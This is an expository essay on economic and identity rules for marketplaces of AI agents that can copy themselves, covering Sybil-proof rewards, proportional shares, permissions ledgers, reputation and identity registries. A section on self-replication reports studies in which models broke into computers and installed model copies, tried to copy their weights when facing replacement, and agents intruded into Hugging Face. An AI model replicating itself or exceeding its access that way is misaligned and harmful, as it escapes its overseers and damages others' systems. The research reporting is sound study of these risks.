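The conflict between resisting false names and resisting collusion is clearest when a buyer pays for referrals. Suppose the purchasing agent needs a rare part and asks the agents it knows, which ask others until one finds a seller. The buyer rewards every agent in the chain that leads to the answer, so that each has a reason to pass the question on. An agent in the chain can then pose as several consecutive agents to collect several rewards, and several real agents can collude by posing as one.

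Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism*, proved that a reward rule can't prevent both false names and collusion if it pays everyone in the chain and depends only on positions in it. To deter one agent from posing as three, its reward must be at least the sum of the three rewards. To deter three agents from posing as one, the single reward must be at most that sum, so the two must be equal.

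But an agent can also split in two steps, and the rule has to deter each step. The reward for a single agent must be at least the sum of the rewards for two agents, and each of those two rewards must be at least the sum of the rewards for two neighboring agents in the chain of three. The middle agent's reward is in both of these last sums, so the single reward must be at least the sum of all three rewards plus the middle reward again. Both conditions can hold only if the middle agent gets nothing.

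A rule that pays fixed amounts only to the first and last agents resists both kinds of manipulation. However, the agents in between gain nothing by passing the question on, so any real effort or expense would give them a reason not to.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a rule that pays everyone and prevents false names, but prevents collusion only between pairs. With one choice of settings, it pays these rewards:

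| Length of chain | First agent | Second agent | Third agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900 | – | – | $900 |
| 2 | $300 | $600 | – | $900 |
| 3 | $100 | $200 | $400 | $700 |

The second agent in a chain of two gets $600. If it posed as two agents, it would still get $600 ($200 + $400). A lone agent would lose $200 by posing as three, but three real agents would gain $200 in total by posing as one. The buyer couldn't tell them from an honest agent that had found the answer alone.

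## Rules for agents that really can multiply

An agent that poses as three agents can still do only the work of one. If its owner starts two more copies, there really are three agents, and all three can negotiate or write code at the same time. The sensor supplier could run one sales agent today and five hundred tomorrow, all with the same price list and memory.

When a new name appears in a marketplace, it may belong to any of these:

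| | Extra work it can do | Its goal | If a rule treats it as a separate participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| False name | None | The same, because it is the same agent | One party collects extra rewards or votes for nothing |
| Working copy | As much as the original | The same | Paying it for work is fair, but its vote only repeats the original's |
| Drifted descendant | As much as the original | Partly different | Mostly fair, although it may escape the original's debts |

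Tests that catch false names can miss copies. For example, ten copies on ten rented computers would pass the simultaneous puzzle test described earlier.

An agent that copies the file holding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) produces a perfect replica, so *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) doesn't count this as Darwinian evolution. In that paper's experiments, very small models instead have to write the code and training material for their offspring, which leaves room for errors. Commercial agents are more likely to drift from the original after they are copied, as owners edit their instructions and each copy builds up its own memories. Nobody can yet measure an agent's goals directly, so a marketplace can't tell when a copy has drifted far enough to count as a different agent. Its rules therefore need to work whether the copy is still the same agent or a different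 one.

### When the number of participants is a choice

The auctions and votes described so far are designed for a fixed set of owners with separate interests, who may misreport what they want or use extra names. Copying undermines several of the assumptions behind these designs.

Nine copies of one supplier's agent have no more reason to undercut one another than nine stores with the same owner do, so adding copies doesn't increase competition the way adding participants normally does.

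Many mechanisms also add up participants' preferences. If a marketplace chooses between two delivery standards by adding up how much each agent values them, an owner can change the outcome by starting more agents with the same preference. When agents only represent owners, the marketplace should count each owner's interest once. It is less clear what to do about agents with interests of their own.

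Penalties deter only agents that have something to lose. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that personal punishment may not deter minds that willingly sacrifice themselves for a group's goal, and suggest that sanctions may have to target the group's goals or the minds' creators instead.

Even false-name-proofness is the wrong standard for agents that can copy themselves. It requires that an owner do best with a single name, but an owner whose ten copies complete ten jobs should earn more than one whose single agent completes one. A rule for copies has to pay owners for the extra work done, regardless of how many copies they use.

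Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argue that such difficulties arise because economic institutions developed around humans. An ordinary service contract ties a skill, a duty to perform and a claim to payment to one lasting person. That makes sense when nobody can copy a skill cheaply, but software lets an owner separate all of these.

### Equal shares per head

Suppose a marketplace divides 100 units of free computing time equally among the agents that take part. With ten agents, each gets 10 units. If one agent adds nine copies of itself, its lineage gets 10 of the 19 shares, or about 52.6 units, and the other nine agents get about 5.3 units each.

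The other owners can respond by copying their agents too. Let each running agent cost its owner *c* units. An owner that runs *x* agents, while all the others together run *y*, ends up with

100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *cx*.

One more agent raises the owner's share by about 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)², so the owner keeps adding agents until this gain falls to *c*. If all ten owners do the same, *y* is 9*x* and the gain from one more agent is 900*x*/(10*x*)², or 9/*x*. Each owner therefore stops at 9/*c* agents. Together they run 90/*c* agents at a cost of *c* each, so their total cost is 90 units whatever *c* is.

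When copies get cheaper, owners make more of them and save nothing, as with the false names they bought to share a $1,000 reward. The loss grows with the number of owners, from half the prize for two owners to 99% for a hundred. The economist Gordon Tullock analysed contests of this form in 1980, using lobbyists competing for a political favour.

Unlike false names, copies can earn money, but this does not fully fix the problems with equal shares per head. If an agent costs 0.10 units and does useful work worth 0.06, its net cost is 0.04, so each owner runs 225 agents and the ten owners still lose 90 units in total. If an agent earns more than it costs, owners will run as many as their hardware allows, and equal shares per head will favour whoever has the most hardware.

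The marketplace could count the agents on a date before it announces the prize. That works once, but owners who expect another prize will keep spare copies ready.

### Shares in proportion to something scarce

A marketplace can divide the prize according to something that copying doesn't increase, such as computing power or money, rather than the number of agents. An owner with 10% of the computing power would then get 10% of the prize, whether it ran one agent or a thousand.

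Bitcoin works roughly like this. Its "miners" compete for new coins by guessing answers to a puzzle, and each miner's average reward is proportional to its computing power. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked whether any other rule would do as well. They set four conditions:

- The reward depends on how much power each account has, whoever owns it.
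- The rule pays out the whole reward.
- Nobody gains by splitting their power among several accounts.
- No group can merge its accounts, share the reward in proportion to each member's power, and leave every member better off.

They proved that only the proportional rule meets all four. The main step can be shown with an example in which one miner has three of ten units of power and seven others have one each. If the large miner split into three accounts, there would be ten identical accounts, and each would have to receive a tenth. The rule must therefore pay the large miner at least three tenths to keep it from splitting. But if the rule paid more, three one-unit miners would gain by merging. So the large miner gets exactly three tenths, and the seven others share the rest equally. Repeating the argument covers cases with two large miners, then three, and so on.

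A rule that gives small miners more than a proportional share fails one of these conditions. Suppose the reward is divided in proportion to the square root of each account's power. If one miner has 81 units and another has 9, their square roots are 9 and 3, so the smaller miner gets 25% instead of the 10% it would get under the proportional rule. But the larger miner can split into 81 one-unit accounts, which cuts the smaller miner's share to below 4%. If the smaller miner splits too, the shares return to 90% and 10%.

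Chen and colleagues take each miner's power as given, so the theorem doesn't rule out a race to acquire whatever the rule counts. If ten owners can buy computing power solely to win the prize, the earlier calculation applies, and they spend 90 units in total. The race doesn't start if owners already hold enough for other reasons. For example, if each of ten owners keeps 1,000 units on deposit anyway, an owner who deposits one more gains only 0.009 units of the prize, which may be less than the deposit costs.

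Paying the whole prize to one random winner also encourages miners to pool. Small miners working alone may wait years for their first reward, and a pool gives them a steadier income. In 2019 the largest pool had about a fifth of Bitcoin's computing power. Chen and colleagues prove that no such lottery can prevent both splitting and pooling if miners dislike risk. If splitting doesn't raise a miner's chance of winning, two equal miners that merge have at least twice the chance that either had alone, and each gets half the prize when they win. Miners who dislike risk prefer these smaller, more frequent rewards. A marketplace can avoid the problem by giving every participant its fixed share instead of drawing a winner.

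One objection to proportional shares is that they favour the rich. An owner with 60% of the stakes gets 60% of every prize, and a newcomer with no stake gets nothing. The rule doesn't by itself change the ratio between owners' stakes. If two owners with 60 and 40 units each earn 10% and reinvest all of it, they have 66 and 44. But the ratio can still grow, because a small owner may need its income to cover fixed costs while a large one can reinvest nearly everything.

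A marketplace that still wants equal shares can drop the first of the four conditions and look at who is behind each account. It can then pay each verified owner the same amount, however many agents that owner runs. Anyone who wants a larger share would have to create more owners instead of more agents, which is hard if each owner must be a unique human and easy if a newly registered company counts.

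### Votes for minds that can be copied

Shareholders vote in proportion to what they own, so they gain no votes by spreading their shares over several accounts. A marketplace could likewise weight votes by stake, or it could give each verified owner one vote. Either rule is reasonable as long as agents vote only on behalf of their owners.

The question is harder for software whose own interests might matter. Bostrom and Shulman write about *digital minds*, some of which might be conscious. They argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. If 1,000 people vote 600 to 400, the smaller side can win by producing 201 new voters. Identity checks wouldn't stop this, since every new voter really exists.

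One solution is to divide a vote whenever its holder makes a copy. If a mind made three copies, each of the four would have a quarter of a vote, so copying could never add votes. But the copies might come to disagree, and each would have only a quarter of a vote because of a decision it didn't make.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two beings that differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status. But they think the law might limit the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication, to reduce the incentive to make them. Regulating copying itself would be intrusive, because society would have to govern what happens on any computer able to run a digital mind, including private ones.

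Equal payments raise the same problem as equal votes. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that if copying continues until copies earn just enough to cover the cost of running them, claims on public money will grow practically without limit. If a fixed monthly fund at first paid each recipient $1,000 and the number of recipients doubled every month, each would receive less than a dollar after ten months. A basic income for digital minds would therefore require limits on copying almost from the start.

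Shulman and Bostrom also note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. If it is another instance, a single vote shared by the original and its copies seems fair at first, but less so as their lives and opinions diverge.

These are tentative proposals about minds that may not exist yet. A reply, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, calls the list too anthropomorphic and compares it to an adaptation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If digital minds don't divide into lasting individuals, a right that belongs to "each person" has no clear holder. Today's marketplaces can avoid this question by giving votes to owners.

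### What a copy inherits

The supplier's agent owes the firm 2,000 sensors, has two years of good reviews and may spend up to a set limit. If its owner copies it, the rules must determine what happens to the obligation, the reviews and the spending limit.

Gurney and Morstatter show that the software doesn't answer the question. They simulated 16 providers that planned routes for eight customers, and copied each provider's planning ability once. The 32 planners then handled 64 prepaid tasks under three sets of rules:

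| | New supplier | Licensed capacity | Split with a shared duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the copy becomes | An independent supplier | Extra capacity for the original, used by temporary workers without accounts | A successor in the original's lineage |
| Who owns the copied skill | The copy | The original | The copy |
| Who has to do the task | The copy | The temporary worker | Any member of the lineage |
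| Who receives the payment | The copy | The original | The member that did the task |
| Participants with accounts at the end | 40 | 24 | 40 |

The three runs had identical routes, completion times and results, and differed only in ownership, duties and payments. Every task succeeded and every provider started with an empty account, so the simulation doesn't show how the rules would perform when something goes wrong.

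The differences matter to a buyer when an agent fails to deliver. If a copy counts as a new supplier, an owner can give it the risky contracts and abandon it when one fails. Under the licensing rules, the temporary worker has the duty but no money, so the buyer would need a claim against the original. The shared duty protects the buyer better, because any surviving member still owes the sensors. But in this version the successor inherits the commitment without the original's balance, so an owner could leave the money in one agent and let the others default. To prevent this, the buyer needs a claim on the whole lineage's money as well as its labour.

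*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that pay their own running costs and describes three ways to handle their copies' money. Each copy can have its own wallet, share one with the developer, or keep its own and pass on part of any surplus, like a tax. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. A shared wallet gives creditors something to claim and lets the developer cut off funding, both of which are harder with separate wallets.

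#### Reputation

If each copy of an agent keeps the original's good reviews, reputation no longer deters fraud. An owner with two well-reviewed copies could use one to ship defective goods and the other to continue the honest business, keeping the profits of both.

To prevent this, fraud by any copy has to count against the whole lineage. Bostrom and Shulman likewise suggest that related instances might share responsibility and reputation, much as a person remains responsible for what they did years ago. Copies can share good reviews too, because exact copies running on the same model should perform alike, but the reviews become less informative as the copies diverge.

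Shared blame can be unfair to someone who buys a copy of an agent. One solution would be to separate the two copies' records after a publicly registered sale, so that later frauds by one owner don't count against the other. A marketplace would then have to watch for owners who sell copies to themselves.

A broader option is to judge all agents that run on the same model as a group. Dean Ball, in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, considers blacklisting every ownerless instance of a model if some of them commit crimes. Ball thinks this would give the AI agents that increasingly develop new models a reason to align those models well. But it would also punish lineages that have nothing in common except the model.

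#### Permissions

Current coding agents often pass all their permissions to the helper agents they start. *AuthorityLens* (2026) measured how much agents in several coding tools could do on their own. In OpenAI's Codex, eligible helpers had the same permissions as the main agent that started them. In OpenCode's standard mode, a helper meant only for exploring code could do everything the main agent could. Gemini's tool limited some of its helpers much more tightly.

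Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* why checking each copy separately isn't enough. If an agent is allowed to spend 100 units and its owner replaces it with two modified copies, each copy can pass a check against the original limit, but together they can spend 200. Copies can also combine their permissions. If one is allowed to read customer records and another is allowed to send messages outside the company, together they can leak the records, even if the original had no permission to do so.

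In their system, copying an agent divides its authority. If the original has spent 30 of its 100 units, the copies' budgets can add up to no more than 70. A central ledger locks out the original and activates the copies in one step, so the original and the copies can never spend at the same time. In the prototype, a permission that can't be divided, such as access to a database, goes to only one copy.

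The ledger also records every agent's ancestors. When an owner revokes an ancestor's authority, all its descendants lose theirs, including any that were offline at the time. Their next requests fail, so nobody has to find them first. Restoring an older version of an agent doesn't restore the money it has already spent. A new version needs approval from someone the proposer doesn't control, so an agent can't approve its own successor through a second account.

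Zhu and Wang's proofs of these properties assume that every protected action passes through the ledger's checks, that the ledger is secure, and that it has a record of every descendant. Their prototype gave the expected answer in all 64 test runs (32 decisions in two setups). These results support the design's logic more than its security, because the prototype doesn't verify who is making a request. The system also can't control a copy that runs on someone else's computer and pays from its own wallet.

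A copy should receive only a share of anything the original could use up, such as a budget or a vote. The original and all its copies should together remain answerable for debts and fraud. Otherwise, an owner could gain by making copies that do no extra work.

### How selection favours whatever spreads

In the copying contest, owners were assumed to calculate what is best for them, but lineages that copy themselves more can take over even if nobody calculates anything. Suppose one lineage of supplier agents refunds unhappy customers and grows by 10% a week. Another gives no refunds, spends the savings on more copies and grows by 20% a week. If the second lineage starts with 1% of the agents, it will have half of them after about a year and 99% after two.

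In this example, no agent changes its behaviour. Exact copying prevents new traits from appearing, but it doesn't stop selection among lineages that already differ. Drift adds new traits for selection to act on, and agents that revise their own code could add such traits quickly. A change that makes an agent slightly better at getting computing power will spread even if the agent's owner never wanted it.

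Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated selection could override what governments and voters want in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run. Selection can also favour useful traits if the rules reward them. If customers can identify a lineage that refuses refunds and stop buying from it, it will grow more slowly than an honest competitor. Equal shares per agent favour agents that copy themselves cheaply, while proportional shares favour those that accumulate wealth. Where fraud goes unpunished, both rules leave fraudulent lineages with more money for copies.

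### How far self-replication has got

Most copying today is deliberate, because owners start more instances when they have more work. Copying a few files of instructions and memory is enough to duplicate an agent that rents its model, but the model's provider can then shut down the copies. An agent that can copy its model's weights to another computer doesn't depend on a model provider.

In tests, AI models can now break into a vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to do this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research study. The success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Over a similar period, it rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These models installed a copy of an open model because they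 had no access to their own weights. The open models did copy themselves, and the best of them succeeded 33% of the time.

In one run, an open model spread to three more computers in under three hours without human help before the researchers stopped it. Each target computer had one easily exploited weakness and no defences, so the success rates would probably be lower against well-protected systems. The rates also exclude runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82.

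Researchers have also built a prototype computer virus that runs an AI model on the machines it infects and uses the model to work out how to infect more. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 467* that the team came from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow. Such a virus doesn't have to earn money, because its victims pay for the computing.

Air and colleagues measured whether models can replicate, not whether they tend to. On tendency, they cite an experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure, and another in which some tried to copy their weights after learning that they would be replaced. Both experiments created situations that encouraged copying. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to replicate,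 according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are a more recent case. They acted without human approval, but Ball notes that they did not copy their weights or try to get their own computing power. OpenAI could still have stopped them by switching off its own machines.

To last without an owner or stolen computers, a lineage must also cover its running costs with its own income and start new copies faster than others shut them down, according to Qu and colleagues. In April 2026 they found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading agents completed only about 2.5% of freelance projects, but agents have improved a great deal since then. They also report that one agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000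 blog posts.

People who follow this evidence disagree about how worrying it is. Ball considers agents without owners inevitable, partly because some people have said they intend to release them. Ball thinks the cost of computing is the only built-in limit on their numbers. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that self-replicating AI is coming soon, but describes the threat as less novel than it seems. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped using autonomous replication as a threshold for stricter safeguards or holding back a release.

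Rules that hold owners responsible don't work on an agent that has no owner. Ball opposes a total ban on ownerless agents because it would push some that might have worked lawfully into crime. Ball would instead give each one a permanent identifier, so that businesses could refuse to deal with known offenders and authorities could freeze their assets. An agent that could start a copy under a new identifier would escape both measures, so the registry of identifiers would have to record which agent each copy came from.

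## Who could run shared identity and reputation registries

Before the firm orders sensors again, it would like to look up each supplier's agent in a shared registry that shows who owns the agent, whether it is a copy of one that cheated, and how its earlier orders went. Somebody has to run the registry, pay for it and decide whom to remove.

| | Platform or card network | Registry anyone may join | Federation of institutions | Public authority |
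|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues identities | The operator, to agents it admits | Owners, to their own agents | Each member, to its own customers | A government office or a firm it licenses |
| Who can revoke them | The operator | Usually only the holder | The member that issued them | The authority, usually with a right of appeal |
| Who bears a cheated buyer's loss | Whoever the operator's terms name | The buyer | Whoever the members' agreement names, or else the buyer | The owner, if a court can reach it |
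| Who may be shut out | Competitors, and owners who run agents on their own machines | Almost nobody | Customers of institutions that haven't joined | Foreigners and people without documents |
| If the operator is captured or leaves | Sellers may lose their records | Records survive, but whoever can change the software can change the rules | Other members can carry on without it | Every market that relies on the registry suffers |

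### A platform or card network

A marketplace or card network already has contracts with its sellers and can cut them off. It earns a fee on each sale, which pays for checking sellers and gives it a reason to keep fraud low. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the card network's existing rules determine whether a bank or the shop covers the loss.

But the operator mostly cares about its own customers. Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform has no incentive to issue identities to agents it doesn't control, such as those people run on their own machines.

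Sellers also depend on the operator for their reputation. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.95, a supplier that had to start again under a new name earned no profit for six months, which cost it about $10,600 in today's money. If the supplier can't take its record to another platform, its current one can raise its fee by up to about $530 a month before leaving becomes worthwhile. A platform that sells sensors itself might also remove competing sellers and claim that it was preventing fraud.

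### SAGA, a design with a central provider

Syros and colleagues built and tested SAGA, a system in which users register their agents with a central Provider. It shows how an operator can control access without reading every message.

Suppose the firm wants to hear only from sales agents at one supplier. It registers its purchasing agent with the Provider and uploads a batch of one-time keys and a contact policy, which might allow that supplier's sales agents ten keys each. When a sales agent asks for contact, the Provider checks the policy and gives it one key. The two agents use the key to work out a shared secret, and the purchasing agent issues a token that expires after a set time or number of requests. The agents then talk directly. If the supplier misbehaves, the firm changes its policy and the Provider stops handing out keys.

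Syros and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack. The system rejected seven. In the eighth, the attacker held a valid token and could communicate only until the token ran out. With the agents and the Provider on three continents, the checks would add about 0.165 seconds to tasks that take between half a minute and six minutes.

These results depend on an honest Provider whose records nobody can tamper with. A dishonest Provider could ignore contact policies or refuse keys to a competitor's agents. The design includes a partial safeguard, a separate certificate authority that vouches for users' and agents' keys. In the prototype, however, the Provider also runs the certificate authority, so an attacker who took over the Provider could probably impersonate any agent.

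Syros and colleagues also say that SAGA prevents Sybil attacks because every agent needs a unique registered identity. But one user can register many agents, and checking that a user is human doesn't stop them from opening a second account.

SAGA doesn't score past conduct or compensate victims. Nobody has yet designed the protocols that would link several Providers. If the only Provider closed, agents could use up their existing tokens but couldn't get new ones.

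### A registry anyone may join

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents hold their own wallets and identities and build a record on a blockchain, so that they can earn trust without a central intermediary. No company could then raise the supplier's fees or take away its record, and a small foreign supplier could join the same day.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes one technical basis for shared identity registries, the *decentralised identifier*. Its holder controls it without a central authority, and it points to a file with the keys needed to check the holder's signatures. The simplest kind is derived directly from a cryptographic key and needs no registration, which suits an agent that exists for one task. Another kind is anchored to the Bitcoin blockchain, which makes it hard to censor and suits long-lived agents.

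The same features protect a supplier that cheats, because nobody can expel it and a new identifier costs almost nothing. Scores in an open registry like ERC-8004's can mean very little, because anyone can write reviews cheaply. Buyers could pay outside services to filter the entries, but if most buyers used the same service, it could shut suppliers out much as a platform can, even though it has no contract with them.

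### A federation of institutions

In a federation, banks, universities or marketplaces each check their own customers and accept one another's results. MIT's Project NANDA similarly aims to share reputation signals among many operators. Tomašev and colleagues describe how such results could be shared as *verifiable credentials*, signed statements that software can check. For example, a marketplace could sign a statement that a supplier had completed 200 orders. The supplier would keep the statement and show it to a firm, which would believe it only if the firm trusted that marketplace.

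Supporters like that no single member controls the federation, but each member has a reason to check suppliers too little. Suppose a proper check costs $200, and one unchecked supplier in fifty steals $20,000. Skipping a check then costs buyers $400 on average, so the check is worthwhile for the federation as a whole. But if twenty members' customers share the losses equally, the member that skips the check saves $200 while its own customers lose only $20. The federation can correct this by making the member that admitted a supplier repay that supplier's victims.

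Expelling a careless member hurts its honest customers. In 2011 intruders used the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar to issue false certificates for Google and other websites. Browser makers stopped accepting any of DigiNotar's certificates, including those used by Dutch government sites, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

### A public authority

Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in their survey *An Economy of AI Agents* that legal identity is an invention. China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames to tax people, and companies today must register with a state to sue or be sued in its courts. Private record-keeping and merchants' clubs supported trade before modern regulation, but even credit-rating agencies need to know whom they are rating.

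Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to register agents. The first would tie each agent to a person or company that answers for everything it does. This is simple, but the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and instructions such as "go make $1 million" leave an agent a lot of freedom. The second would make agents legal persons with assets that a court can seize, much like the algorithmic corporation described earlier. They also suggest that agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure may need a licence, but leave open whether public or private bodies should issue it.

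Only a government can make registration compulsory. Tomašev and colleagues note that the law could even ban deals with unregistered agents, so an agent that lost its registration would also lose its lawful business. The main objection to this power is that a government could deregister its critics' agents, or a clerical error could close every market to an honest supplier. A government also has little power over a supplier abroad unless it can control that supplier's access to local buyers.

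### Removing an agent

News of a revocation has to reach everyone who might still trust the agent. If a firm checked a live list before every deal, revocations would take effect immediately. But the list's operator would see whom the firm deals with, and the firm would have to stop trading whenever the list was offline.

The usual alternative is to let credentials expire quickly. A supplier that defrauds one buyer every ten minutes could defraud up to 144 more after its exposure if its credential lasts a day. A five-minute credential would limit it to at most one more, but an issuer serving a million agents would have to renew about 3,300 credentials a second. SAGA's tokens are a compromise, since each covers only one pair of agents and a limited number of requests.

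A registry needs to keep the link between an agent and its owner even after it revokes the agent's keys. At a July 2026 session of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, one participant observed that an audit still has to find who was responsible after sessions end and credentials expire. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) also record the question of whether anyone would define "durable ownership".

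A registry also needs a rule for how long bad records last. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that accidentally broke one contract should stay on a blacklist forever. They cite economic models in which deleting records helps, for example by keeping buyers from concentrating on a few agents with long histories. In another cited model, cooperation among long-lived players always breaks down when players can manipulate their own records. Deleting records after a fixed period may therefore be reasonable, but an agent shouldn't be able to trigger the deletion of its own record.

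### The sandbox economy and who pays for its walls

Tomašev and colleagues use the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade. They classify these economies by whether someone designed them or they grew on their own, and by their *permeability*, which is how much they and the human economy affect each other. They think current trends lead to a fully permeable economy that nobody designed, in which agents trade in existing markets.

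They worry that a failure among agents could spread. Automated trading probably worsened the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion of share value in 15 minutes. To contain failures, they suggest giving agents a separate currency, controlling its exchange into ordinary money, and checking credentials where the agent economy meets the human one. The two economies would still need some connection, because a completely sealed agent economy would be useless to people.

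No single participant can decide how permeable the economy is. A marketplace that turns away unverified agents loses their business to competitors, while the extra safety benefits everyone.

Marketplaces may fail to build a shared registry even when all of them would benefit, because each would rather let the others pay. Suppose a registry costs $10 million a year to run and saves each of fifty marketplaces $1 million in fraud. Together they would gain $40 million, but a marketplace that built it alone would lose $9 million. If they split the cost, each would gain $800,000, but one that used the registry without paying would gain the full $1 million. The first marketplace to join also gains little, because an identity is useful only where others accept it.

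A company could charge for access instead, but it would then have the same worrying power over sellers as a commercial platform. Competitors can sometimes share the cost, as they have with card networks. Mastercard began as an association of banks and became a publicly traded company only in 2006. Those banks already had customers, contracts and a regulator, whereas agents' owners may have nothing in common.

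Operators would also need to cooperate on emergency stops, because no single operator could halt the damage if a faulty identity service sent bad data to many marketplaces. Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan for this, and that it is unclear whether an operator that triggered a wide halt would have legal protection.

### How far the Let's Encrypt comparison holds

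The closest precedent Reid and colleagues name is Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates behind secure web connections. They say its use became nearly universal, but nobody has the standing or funding to build an equivalent for agents. They suggest a standards body with government funding.

Let's Encrypt shows that a nonprofit can supply shared infrastructure free of charge when sponsors cover the cost. But its job is easier than running a supplier registry. It checks only that an applicant controls a domain name, which software can do in seconds, and it relies on an existing system that gives each name to one holder. A fraudster who gets certificates for forty domain names does no harm to encryption, but would look like forty suppliers in a supplier registry.

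A few browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust, and they created demand for certificates by warning users about sites without secure connections. No one plays this role for agents yet, although a few large AI companies or marketplaces could.

The comparison therefore works for a service that ties an agent's key to a company's web address, but not for one that establishes who owns the company, whether two companies share an owner, or whether either delivers good sensors. Those checks need documents, investigation and evidence about past orders, and the total cost of each rises with every extra applicant.

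### Standards work in late 2026

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has finished standards for decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials. Work on applying them to agents is less advanced.

*OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) proposes a registry that issues credentials and records each one in a log that allows additions but no deletions. The log would help outsiders notice if a captured operator issued false identities. The proposal also defines a trust score in which correct signatures count for 25% and users' ratings for 2%, so a supplier that signed everything properly but shipped defective goods might still score well. The draft is an individual submission to the IETF, which anyone can make, so its existence is little evidence of support. It expires in January 2027, and other drafts use the same abbreviation.

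*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), is further along because an IETF working group has adopted it. It explains how to apply existing login and permission standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. Adoption means the group will develop the text, not that the IETF has approved it as a standard.

Other IETF groups cover related problems. One, announced in the IETF's *WG Action*, is working on ways for bots to prove which company or product they belong to. Another group's approved charter, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), covers helping software find agents and learn how to contact them, but excludes managing agents' identities and evaluating trust. In non-binding votes at the July session, participants supported forming a further group on agent communication by 154 to 51, but opposed its proposed scope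 by 124 to 38.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February it published a draft for comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk scheduled for November.

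A W3C community group heard a proposal for agent identity and delegation in April 2026, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). Presenting a proposal to such a group doesn't make it a W3C standard. At the same meeting, the group discussed a bot that had posted to its mailing list without permission. The group responded to the bot by banning all non-human agents from the list.
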